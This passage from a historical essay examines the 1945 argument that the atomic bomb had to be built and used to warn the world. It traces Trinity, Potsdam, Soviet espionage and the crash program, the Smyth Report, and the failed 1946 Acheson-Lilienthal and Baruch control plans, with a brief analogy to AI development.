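Arthur Compton took the opposite view in his cover letter to the report by Franck and colleagues, dated June 12, 1945. If the United States did not use the bomb in this war, he wrote, "the world would have no adequate warning as to what was to be expected" in the next one. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, objects that the committee had discussed the danger of a future atomic war in far more depth than Compton did. That is true, but Compton's point only makes sense as a claim that a harmless explosion would not be an adequate warning, and he gave no reason for thinking so.

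A few weeks later, Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, stated this view most fully in a letter to Szilard explaining why he would not join the protest against using the bomb. One copy of the letter is dated July 4, 1945, and the copy Wellerstein found in Oppenheimer's papers is dated July 2. Teller saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon. He thought that the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely countries would use it in a real conflict, whatever agreements they had signed, so the only slim chance of survival was to abolish war. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote, "Our only hope is in getting the facts of our results before the people," and added that for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

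Teller hedged the remark about combat use, and his main point was that scientists had no right to a say in how the country used the bomb just because they happened to have built it. He thought the people as a whole should decide, which they could do only if the government lifted the secrecy. He sent a copy of the letter to Oppenheimer with a note saying he believed they agreed, at least on the main points. In his memoirs, about five decades later, Teller no longer agreed with much of the letter and wrote that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman.

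James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the Interim Committee, gave the same reason after the war in a letter to Stimson, who described it to the radio commentator Raymond Swing in February 1947. According to Stimson, one of Conant's main reasons for recommending the bomb's use was that nothing else would wake the world up to the need to abolish war altogether, and that no technical demonstration could have taken the place of actual use, with its horrible results.

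This is weaker evidence of what Conant thought in 1945 than Teller's letter is of what Teller thought, because by 1947 the bombing had critics and Conant had urged Stimson to answer them. *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) did so mainly by describing Japan's refusal to surrender and the likely casualties of an invasion. In their September 1944 memo to Stimson, Conant and Bush had left open whether the first demonstration would be over enemy territory or in the United States. So Conant either became convinced over the following months that only a city would do, or remembered having been surer than he was. He certainly already cared about control in 1945. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Raps Atom Secrecy* (1945), he told a Senate subcommittee in November of that year that international control was "the only line of defense" against the bomb.

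### Carrying on after Germany

By early 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and some people at Los Alamos wondered why they were still building a weapon meant to forestall a German one. Robert Wilson, a former pacifist who headed the laboratory's research division, put up notices for a meeting called something like "Impact of the Gadget" ("gadget" was the laboratory's word for the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him that army security would make trouble for him and suggested dropping the idea. Wilson went ahead and invited Oppenheimer, who dominated the discussion. Perhaps twenty people attended. Wilson told this story in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (1982).

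Oppenheimer reminded the group that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to organize the United Nations, and asked whether it would be bad for them to do so without knowing about the atomic bomb. The group thought it would. They also suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody had shown it "in some dramatic way". By the end they generally agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it, if only so that the people making the peace would know that such weapons were possible.

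The plan had a timing problem, because the San Francisco conference opened on April 25 and ended with the signing of the United Nations Charter on June 26, three weeks before Trinity. In a separate memoir, *A Reluctant Division Leader*, Wilson says that when his division took on measurements for the Trinity test in March, it expected to have three or four months. On the day the conference opened, Stimson told Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that the bomb would probably be ready within four months. Anyone at the meeting who knew the schedule could have seen that the delegates would probably finish before the test. The best defense of Oppenheimer's argument is that the United Nations would begin its work only after the signing, and could do so knowing about the bomb.

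Almost all of this rests on what Wilson remembered 37 years later. He said exact dates were hard to remember, placed the meeting somewhere between January and April, and had forgotten its full title. He also wasn't sure whether his preference for a demonstration came from this discussion or from the Chicago scientists, whom he visited about once a month as a courier. In his memoir he doesn't mention the meeting, and writes that his division "pitched in with gusto" on the Trinity work. The memoir is short and mostly about physics, so this doesn't show that the meeting never happened. But it leaves open how much the argument influenced anyone, and Wilson himself called the group's conclusion a "rationalization".

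Other evidence suggests that the work would have continued even without a new reason. Richard Feynman, another Los Alamos physicist, said near the end of his life that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. On March 27, 1945, an official asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard of no one, and that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorized the project. They agreed that the project would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race.

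Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. Byers calls him a notable exception among people who seldom questioned whether to continue. Rotblat published his full account of his reasons only in 1985, so it too depends on an old man's memory, but nobody disputes that he left. The people at Wilson's meeting faced roughly the same facts but found another reason to continue.

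### The steps of the argument

Some AI researchers now reason in a similar way about building more capable models. In 1945 the argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Atomic bombs are coming, whatever the scientists on this project do.
2. People who have only heard about such a weapon will not grasp the danger.
3. People who see what it does to a city will.
4. Once they grasp it, they will insist on ending war, or at least on controlling the bomb.
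5. The country that used the bomb will still be able to lead the others to an agreement.

Almost everyone on the project accepted that other countries could build the bomb. As Wilson put it, "if we could do it, then anybody could do it". But the German program had never come close, and the Interim Committee thought Soviet production was three to ten years behind. If the purpose was to warn the world before the next war, the scientists probably had several years to do it, and they could have tried slower methods first. The founding of the United Nations was the only near deadline that anyone at the Los Alamos meeting seems to have raised.

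Nobody knew whether words would convince the public, because secrecy had kept anyone from trying. When Szilard wrote in 1944 that the bomb's power had to sink into the public mind, the public didn't yet know about the bomb. Teller came close to saying this. He wanted people to have the facts, and he thought the government would release them as soon as the military situation allowed. By his own account, then, the facts could reach people through publication as well as through combat use.

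A ruined city seems more frightening than a crater in a desert, which shows nothing of what happens to people. Conant relied on this, but fear didn't reliably produce the response he hoped for. In a February 1947 speech, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Warns of Atom War*, he asked Americans to recognize how grave the problem was without "dwelling exclusively on the devastating effects of atomic war", which might make them hysterical. That same month, Stimson passed on Conant's view that the world had needed the horrible results. Perhaps Conant had come to think that too much fear could keep people from responding usefully.

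The weakest step in this argument is the one from understanding to restraint. Its proponents all understood the danger but disagreed about what should follow. In 1944 Szilard wanted someone to take control of the world's uranium, by force if necessary. Conant wanted an international agency that could inspect mines and run the uranium plants. Compton wrote in 1946 that an air force with atomic bombs, well dispersed over the earth, could now police the world, and that the United States had to hurry because its monopoly would be short. Teller had no faith in agreements about one weapon, but he didn't explain in his letter how countries would get rid of war without other kinds of agreements. If four scientists who had thought about the bomb for years reached four different conclusions, there was little reason to expect governments that had just learned of it to agree on one.

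### Whether an attack would help or hurt an agreement

Franck's committee feared that an unannounced attack would destroy trust in the United States, while supporters of combat use thought anything less would fail to convince governments of the danger. Suppose an agreement requires governments to grasp the danger, which has probability b, and, once they have grasped it, to trust the United States enough to sign, which has probability t. The chance of an agreement is then b × t. An attack probably raises b and lowers t, so both sides could be right.

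To use invented numbers, if a harmless demonstration gives b = 0.6 and t = 0.5, the chance of agreement is 30%. If an attack raises b to 0.9 but cuts t to 0.3, the chance is 27%, slightly worse. Because b cannot go above 1, even an attack that convinced everybody would do no better than the demonstration if it cut t to 0.3. So the argument for using the bomb is strongest if a harmless display would leave most governments unmoved. If a demonstration or a good briefing would largely convince them anyway, an attack can add little and still do all its damage to trust.

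Szilard's account of a meeting with James Byrnes suggests that Franck was right to worry about trust. Szilard had gone to see Byrnes before the Franck Report to discuss an international agreement. He later recalled that Byrnes was concerned about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Szilard was not a neutral witness, but if he remembered correctly, at least one influential official valued the bomb as a way to put pressure on the Soviet Union, whose trust an agreement would need.

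Stimson, who had supported the bombing, was uneasy about this by September 1945. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he advised approaching the Soviets directly and proposing to control and limit the bomb. He thought they would respond more sincerely to that than to an offer made after a series of open or implied threats. His position differed somewhat from Franck's, because he still thought a good approach could succeed after Hiroshima. But he too thought that trust mattered, and that the United States could easily lose it by the way it handled the bomb.

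One reply is that a frightened government will sign an agreement whether or not it trusts the other side. That might be true while only one country has the bomb. But Compton himself expected the monopoly to be short-lived, and a government that expects to have its own bomb in a few years has a good reason to wait.

### Where the building would stop

Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb gave him a clear point at which to quit. Warning the world had no obvious end as a reason to continue, because each failure to alarm people was a reason to do more. If the world was not yet alarmed, that was a reason to finish the bomb. If a test in the desert failed to alarm it, that was a reason to bomb a city, and if one city was not enough, someone could argue for a second city or a bigger bomb.

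The scientists could have set a limit, for example by committing to finish one bomb, show it, make an offer of control and then stop work while other governments considered it. Neither Wilson's account nor Teller's letter includes such a condition. Teller did say he should quit if Szilard convinced him of the moral objections, but that did not depend on whether the warning had succeeded.

Anyone who took the motive of warning the world seriously should have paused at two points at least. The first came after Trinity, when the United States had a working bomb that it could show to anyone. As Wilson remembered it, his group had agreed to build a bomb and demonstrate it, which didn't require an attack. The second came after Hiroshima. If that bombing was a warning to mankind, mankind had received it by August 7. Bombing Nagasaki two days later could only make sense as an attempt to end the war,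 because nobody had had time to respond to the first warning with a proposal.

### Evidence on paper

The scientists who wanted to build or use the bomb as a warning assumed that nothing less drastic would persuade anyone. The bomb project's own history is a good test of this assumption, which is premise 4 of the demonstration argument, because documents and conversations persuaded both the United States and Britain to build the weapon.

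When Alexander Sachs brought Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in October 1939, he gave his own summary aloud because he believed that public figures were "punch-drunk with printer's ink", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). He began with nuclear power and medicine and then turned to bombs. Roosevelt concluded that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up" and told an aide that this required action. A new uranium committee met ten days later, with Szilard and Teller present. The government's support was limited at first to the committee and some research money, and a serious effort to build a bomb didn't begin for another two years.

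That effort also began with written reports. *Report of the Uranium Committee*, which Compton wrote on behalf of a National Academy of Sciences committee in the spring of 1941, recommended a much more intense program over the following six months. That July the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and that material for the first one might be ready by the end of 1943. Churchill's government decided to pursue it. On October 9 Bush briefed Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on the state of research in both countries. The following March, Bush (1942) wrote in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* that he had since expedited the work "in every way possible" on the president's instructions.

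On December 16, 1941, Wallace and Stimson approved Bush's plans for reorganizing the project, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor nine days earlier, which must have made it easier to say yes. Fermi's team would not achieve a chain reaction for another year, and the only evidence was calculations and laboratory measurements, but nobody asked for a demonstration before spending the money.

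In 1944, Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for openness about the bomb. According to Atomic Archive, Bohr knew that the Soviet Union had been aware of the project since 1942. He was sure it would do everything it could to catch up, so he concluded that the West should tell the Soviets about the bomb early and use that openness to begin working toward control. Churchill angrily rejected the idea. Roosevelt listened sympathetically but then sided with Churchill. When Einstein learned of this, he suggested that scientists themselves could quietly inform leading colleagues in other countries, but Bohr thought they should obey the wartime security rules.

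So written and spoken evidence persuaded Roosevelt and Churchill to build the bomb but not to share control of it. They do not seem to have doubted its power much, since the agreement in which they rejected Bohr's proposal also said that they might use the bomb against Japan. This weakens the case a supporter of a demonstration might make, that restraint asks more of a leader than research does and therefore needs stronger evidence. Bohr's proposal was harder to accept because openness meant giving up an advantage to an ally they didn't trust, while building the bomb required only their own governments to act, against an enemy they already feared.

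Bush talked with Roosevelt a few days after the president signed that agreement. Bush suspected afterward that Roosevelt wanted Britain and the United States to keep the bomb to themselves after the war and use it to control the peace of the world, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*. If Bush was right, Roosevelt already believed in September 1944 that the bomb could dominate world politics. Bush told Stimson that such a policy might drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts to build their own.

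## What Trinity and Hiroshima changed in Moscow

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered the kind of effort Bush had feared. The timing seems to count against premise 3 of the demonstration argument, that the benefits of a display outweigh the harm from what it teaches rivals. But a rival can get three things from someone else's new weapon: proof that it works, information about how to build it, and a reason to hurry. Hiroshima supplied the proof and most of the urgency, but Soviet spies had obtained most of the design information before any atomic bomb exploded.

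### The Trinity test

The plutonium bomb relied on implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it starts a runaway chain reaction, and nobody knew how well this would work. At 5:30 a.m. on July 16, 1945, the Los Alamos scientists tested it on top of a 100-foot steel tower at the Alamogordo air base in New Mexico. According to *Who Approved the Trinity Test* (Anders, 1988), the explosion showed that the project had not been an expensive failure and that implosion worked better than many had predicted.

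Groves (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, estimated the Trinity explosion's energy at more than 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The official figure is 21,000 tons, while *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) recommends 24,800. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, analyzed four pieces of glass formed when the heat melted desert sand and got only about 9,100 tons, with a large margin of error. They note that this roughly matches the energy from the plutonium core alone.

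The people Groves described at the site either worked on the project or oversaw it. Oppenheimer was in a control shelter 10,000 yards from the tower, Groves watched with Bush and Conant from 17,000 yards, and Lawrence stood 27 miles away. Groves tried to keep anyone else who saw the explosion from understanding what it was. The air base announced that an ammunition magazine had blown up. It added that the army might have to evacuate a few civilians because of gas shells, presumably to cover an evacuation if radioactive dust drifted over a town. The Office of Censorship helped keep the newspapers to this story.

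Trinity was a test, not a demonstration, although people saw the light 180 miles away. An airport worker in Albuquerque saw the first atomic explosion and, without an explanation, took it for a large ordinary one. He remarked that night that if a few exploding bombs could do this, it must be terrible to have them dropped on a city.

### How the news changed Potsdam

Truman was at Potsdam, near Berlin, to negotiate with Stalin and Churchill over postwar Europe and the war with Japan. On the evening of July 16, Stimson brought him a cable in which Harrison (1945) described the test as if it were surgery: "Diagnosis not yet complete but results seem satisfactory". Groves's full report came by courier on July 21, and Stimson read all of it aloud to Truman and Byrnes. Stimson wrote in his diary that Truman was "tremendously pepped up by it" and said it gave him an entirely new feeling of confidence.

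Churchill noticed the change in Truman at that day's meeting before he knew the reason. The next day he told Stimson that Truman had been "a changed man" who told the Russians what they could not have and "generally bossed the whole meeting", according to the State Department's *Editor's Note* on their conversation. Churchill had argued forcefully against telling the Soviets about the test when he first heard of it, according to Atomic Archive, but now he was inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations.

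After Trinity, Soviet help against Japan also began to look less valuable to American leaders. Stalin had promised to join that war by mid-August, but the Department of Energy writes that Truman and his advisers were no longer sure they wanted him to. On July 24, Stimson (1945) told Truman that General Marshall seemed to feel the United States did not need the Russians.

The test changed American bargaining within a week, although no rival had watched it, and made Truman less inclined to compromise. Franck's committee had hoped that a display would help countries trust one another, but had not considered what a successful explosion might do to the government that owned the bomb. Truman had not seen the explosion either. Hearing the report was enough to change how he behaved, even though General Thomas Farrell, Groves's deputy, wrote in it that the explosion "had to be witnessed to be realized".

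It is doubtful that the new tone won anything. David Holloway, a Stanford historian who used Soviet archives and interviewed many of the Soviet bomb's designers, found that the Americans never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to get concessions, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about his book.

### What the spies had already supplied

In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the report of Britain's MAUD Committee. The Soviet government did nothing with it at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report. In September 1942 Stalin approved a small research project, which the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took over. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. He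 sent a detailed description in June 1945, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

Soviet intelligence reported a date for the Trinity test in advance. In the National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945), dated July 10, Vsevolod Merkulov told Beria that the Americans planned to explode their first bomb that day. He described how the bomb worked and gave its expected power as 5,000 tons of TNT, about a quarter of the official figure for the actual explosion. Beria may well have passed this on before Stalin left for Potsdam on July 16, but historians don't know when Stalin learned that the test had succeeded.

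All this information had led to only a modest effort. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people or fewer were working on the Soviet project in early 1945. That May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Beria had a good description of the bomb but no proof that one would explode, and according to a Soviet intelligence officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly, he still thought the reports might be a trick to make the Soviet Union waste enormous sums on work with no future.

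### Truman's remark to Stalin

On July 24, after the day's session, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. This was a very limited disclosure. Byrnes said in 1958 that he had not wanted Stalin to grasp the bomb's potential, because Stalin might then hurry into the war against Japan. He and Truman therefore agreed that Truman would bring it up in passing.

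Nobody wrote down the exchange at the time. In accounts collected in another State Department *Editor's Note*, Truman recalled Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would make good use of the weapon against the Japanese. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, heard only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter said Stalin just nodded. Truman wrote on the back of a photograph, now in the Truman Library (1945), that Stalin "didn't realize what I was talking about!"

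Stalin almost certainly realized what Truman meant. Marshal Georgy Zhukov recalled him telling Molotov, his foreign minister, that evening that they needed to talk to Kurchatov about speeding up the work. Molotov and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko remembered something similar, so Stalin probably said it, though all three wrote or spoke long afterward. The historian Michael Gordin concludes from Zhukov's account that Truman appears to have accelerated the Soviet bomb, but there is little sign that Stalin acted right away. He was eager to enter the war against Japan before it ended, yet Holloway finds that he did not change the date of his attack after July 24.

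### Hiroshima and the August decree

Stalin changed the date of the Soviet attack on Japan after Hiroshima. Holloway thinks the bombing surprised him, and that he moved the attack forward by 48 hours because he feared losing the territory and rights the Allies had promised him for joining the war. How surprised he could have been depends on what his spies had told him. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Fuchs reported that the Americans meant to use the bomb on Japan if the test succeeded, but Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan.

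On August 20 Stalin signed the decree that turned the research project into a crash program. The decree, *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945, Wilson Center Digital Archive), put a nine-member Special Committee under Beria in charge of everything from uranium mining to building a bomb. The committee would decide how much money, labor and material the program needed, and the state planners would provide it. No other organization could interfere or ask what the program was doing. Under the last article, Beria was to organize more spying on foreign uranium industries and atomic bombs.

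"Ask for whatever you like," Stalin told Kurchatov. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the program in some way, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany. Many of the workers in the Soviet Union were prisoners. This was an extraordinary use of resources for a country that had lost 26 or 27 million citizens in the war and whose western part was in ruins.

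The bombing of Hiroshima settled Beria's doubts about whether the weapon was real and showed that it was more powerful than the spies had estimated, but it taught Soviet designers little about how to build one. Stalin hurried for political reasons. Holloway argues that Stalin did not expect war soon but worried that the United States might use its atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. He therefore wanted a Soviet bomb as quickly as possible, and meanwhile he wanted to show that threats would not work. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves.

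Stalin therefore understood the bomb's importance and chose to race, which is the outcome leaders are supposed to avoid under premise 2. The United States had also done little to offer him an alternative. Holloway finds that from Hiroshima until negotiations opened at the United Nations in June 1946, the two governments never discussed what the bomb meant for them, only the creation of a commission to negotiate.

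### The Smyth Report

The Americans published an official account of how they had made the bomb, the Smyth Report. Truman approved its release on August 9, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, and the public had it by August 12. According to Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the civilian scientists wanted citizens to have the facts, and the army wanted to set the limit of what anyone could say. Groves was willing to reveal which methods of making uranium-235 and plutonium had worked and roughly how, since he thought newspaper readers could work that out anyway, but he held back the engineering details. Critics at the time thought the general picture was the more important secret, because anyone who had it could work out the details while building a bomb.

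Soviet readers studied the Smyth Report closely. One sentence in the first American edition said that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which the by-products of fission choke the chain reaction, had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. The sentence was removed from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translation followed the Princeton text but included the missing sentence word for word. The physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that the Soviets had compared the editions. One of Wellerstein's readers later found the sentence in the British edition too, so the translators may have taken it from there.

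Fuchs had already given Kurchatov more about the bomb itself than the Smyth Report contained, so the report was probably most useful to people who never saw the intelligence. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues what the spies had found, and had to present it in meetings and seminars as his own suggestions. He did not have to hide the source of anything in the Smyth Report, because it was a public book. Publishers in Moscow printed about 30,000 copies, and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read one in a labor camp and lectured on it to his cellmates in a Moscow prison.

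The Smyth Report gave away some design information, mostly about which kinds of factory were worth building. It added little to the proof that a bomb would work or to the urgency of building one, since Hiroshima had come first. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much time it saved the Soviets. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked on France's nuclear program, thought that knowing in advance which approaches could succeed was invaluable to any newcomer. He still considered publication wise on balance, because he expected complete silence to lead to leaks.

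### The first Soviet test and the Franck committee's forecast

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The bomb had about the same power as Trinity and followed the American plutonium design. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. After the explosion, Beria, who distrusted his own scientists, drove over to a Soviet physicist who had officially observed the American tests of 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same.

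The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima, slightly longer than the three or four years the Franck committee had forecast. The test shocked many Americans, though it came two years later than Kurchatov had originally scheduled.

The committee's forecast was right partly because of spies at Los Alamos, whom the committee didn't know about. It had counted on Soviet physicists' own knowledge. Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952, six or seven years after Hiroshima, as the best estimate of when the Soviets could have had a bomb without espionage. By that estimate, the spies saved the Soviets two or three years, and without them the forecast would have been too short.

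In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would get its uranium, although the committee had expected it to have plenty. Kurchatov needed about 50 tonnes of the metal for an experimental reactor and 150 for one that could make plutonium in quantity, and he had started with 700 grams of powder, according to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*. In Central Asia, donkeys carried the ore down mountain paths. When the production reactor started up in 1948, most of its uranium came from captured German stocks and from mines in Germany and Czechoslovakia. A serious breakdown then delayed the work by about a year. The Soviets had the bomb's design in June 1945 and spent most of the next four years getting the plutonium for it.

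### Whether the Soviets would have kept the same pace anyway

Some of this history suggests that American displays made little difference. Soviet physicists had calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, before the German invasion interrupted their work. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that spies rather than physicists produced the Soviet bomb. The program was also growing before Hiroshima. Stalin handed uranium mining to Beria's police in December 1944, when only about 500 people worked in it, and by the following August the Central Asian mines and plants had 2,295 prisoners. A Soviet mission that went to Germany in May 1945 found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov said saved a year on the first reactor. If uranium supply limited the program's pace, and the search for uranium was under way before Trinity, the Soviet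 test might still have come around 1949 whether the Americans hid their bomb or showed it to everyone.

Holloway supports part of this view. He began his research sympathetic to Bohr's appeal for openness, but he thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case. He does think a franker statement at Potsdam might have made the bomb less damaging to U.S.-Soviet relations, though he says Stalin might have heard it as a threat.

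But wanting a bomb didn't mean putting hundreds of thousands of people to work on one. Uranium was scarce partly for lack of effort, and Stalin ended the shortage by sending in more labor than anyone had proposed in May 1945. By Medvedev's figures, the Central Asian plants were processing about 10,000 tonnes of ore by the end of 1945, and 176,000 tonnes in 1947. It is hard to believe that this would have happened as quickly while Beria still suspected a hoax. The estimate of 1951 or 1952 doesn't settle the matter, because it removes only the spies' contribution and still assumes that Hiroshima happened. Premise 3 requires a date for a Soviet program that had the spies but no American display.

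Any such date is a guess. If the United States had tested the bomb in secret and shown nothing, Soviet agents would have reported the success, and Stalin, who had discounted good intelligence before, would have had to decide whether to believe them. But a project that had employed tens of thousands of people would have been hard to hide in peacetime, as Franck's committee recognized. A delay of a year or two seems plausible, but not much longer.

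A demonstration on a desert island would probably have shortened the American lead about as much as Hiroshima did, because it would have given Stalin the same proof and made the monopoly that worried him just as obvious. Premise 3 may therefore have been easier to satisfy in 1945 than the timing of the August decree suggests, since an agreement only had to be worth more than a year or two of head start.

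## The Bikini tests and the failure of international control in 1946

In June 1946 the United States proposed a plan to put atomic energy under international control, and in July it exploded two atomic bombs in front of invited foreign observers. Franck's committee had wanted something like both the plan and the demonstration. The year is a good test of premises 1 and 2 of the demonstration argument, because every government now knew what the bomb could do and had to decide how to respond.

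Governments did at least take the problem seriously. At a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly authorized it the next month. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that public pressure had pushed Truman into supporting international control in autumn 1945, before James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, and he turned to cooperation when it didn't.

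### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Byrnes needed an American proposal for the new commission, and he also wanted to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress. He had his under secretary, Dean Acheson, lead a committee on the subject. It relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that ran dams and power plants. Most of those involved knew very little about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them the basics and then led the drafting. They finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946. Somebody leaked it, and the State Department then published it. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, writes that people took it for the official American position from then on, although Truman and Byrnes did not much like it.

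The board assumed that inspectors could not keep countries from building bombs while they ran their own uranium mines and plants. It wanted a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to control the world's uranium and carry out every "dangerous" activity, meaning any with a military application. The authority would run the mines, the refineries and its own reactors, and would even do research on weapons. Countries could still have licensed and inspected power plants, using fuel from the authority. This would have made cheating easier to recognize, because any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

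The board also proposed that the authority spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain a large advantage.

The plan's technical weak point was that the authority had to supply fuel for power plants, uranium or plutonium, that countries could not easily turn into bombs. Oppenheimer thought it could do this by "denaturing" the fuel, which meant mixing in another form of the same element that was very hard to separate out. Franck's committee had suggested something similar. The board conceded that a country with enough skill could undo the process. Other scientists and Groves soon criticized the idea as impractical, and it never worked well enough to rely on.

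The board also left some political questions open. Under its plan, the United States would hand over its bombs only in the last stage. The board did not say when the United States would stop making new bombs, or whether the UN would destroy the existing ones or keep them for its own use. Zaidi and Dafoe think the vagueness about the existing bombs was probably deliberate, because Americans disagreed strongly about what should happen to them.

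### What Baruch changed

In March Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to represent the United States on the UN commission, and gave him the power to shape policy. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and on June 14 he presented his own version to the commission. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a very different plan.

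| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium mines and refineries | The UN authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them, under inspection or license | No international ownership |
| Early steps | Countries reveal their atomic facilities in stages | A survey of Soviet resources comes first | All countries ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up last, with no date set | The United States keeps them until controls are working | The United States destroys them within three months |
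| Violations | Penalties left open | Swift punishment that no country can veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto stays |

Baruch cared most about punishing treaty violators. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, so one that broke an atomic treaty could block any action against itself. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters and set the penalties in advance, possibly including an atomic attack on the violator.

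Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a Security Council vote would make little difference. Henry Wallace, now secretary of commerce, added that once a treaty was in force, its members would be free to act against a violator anyway. But the veto was the Soviets' main protection in the UN, where they knew the United States and its friends could outvote them in almost any body. Baruch was asking them to give it up for something that hardly improved enforcement. He had also stressed the issue to Americans so often that he had left himself little room to compromise.

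Wellerstein is kinder to Baruch. He argues that the later history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, shows that inspections and violations are the difficult parts of arms control, and that Baruch recognized these problems quickly. Wellerstein seems right about the problems, but that doesn't make abolishing the veto a good solution.

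The order of the steps was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. If the agreement had collapsed after the first step of Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would already have revealed its uranium and perhaps the location of its atomic plants, which an enemy could then bomb, while the United States would still have had all its weapons. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would already have destroyed its weapons in return for a promise that nobody could check. Wallace told Truman in July that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game.

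### The December vote

The Soviet position softened that autumn, at least on paper. David Holloway describes the change using Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). On October 12 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification. On October 29 Molotov, the foreign minister, told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly, and that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". Yet on November 7 he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system, where the Soviet veto would apply. Stalin agreed two days later.

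Baruch pressed for a decision anyway. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included his proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention was enough to stop it. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, follows the talks through two more reports. In the last one, published in May 1948, the commission admitted that it had reached a stalemate.

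### Why the talks failed

Many Soviet officials, and some later historians, thought the United States never meant to give up its monopoly. There is good evidence for this. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. By the middle of 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe write, the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The army had also shrunk quickly after the war, and Wu notes that the government tried to use the bomb to make up for the missing troops. But Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the people who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report believed in it, though they were not running the negotiations by June.

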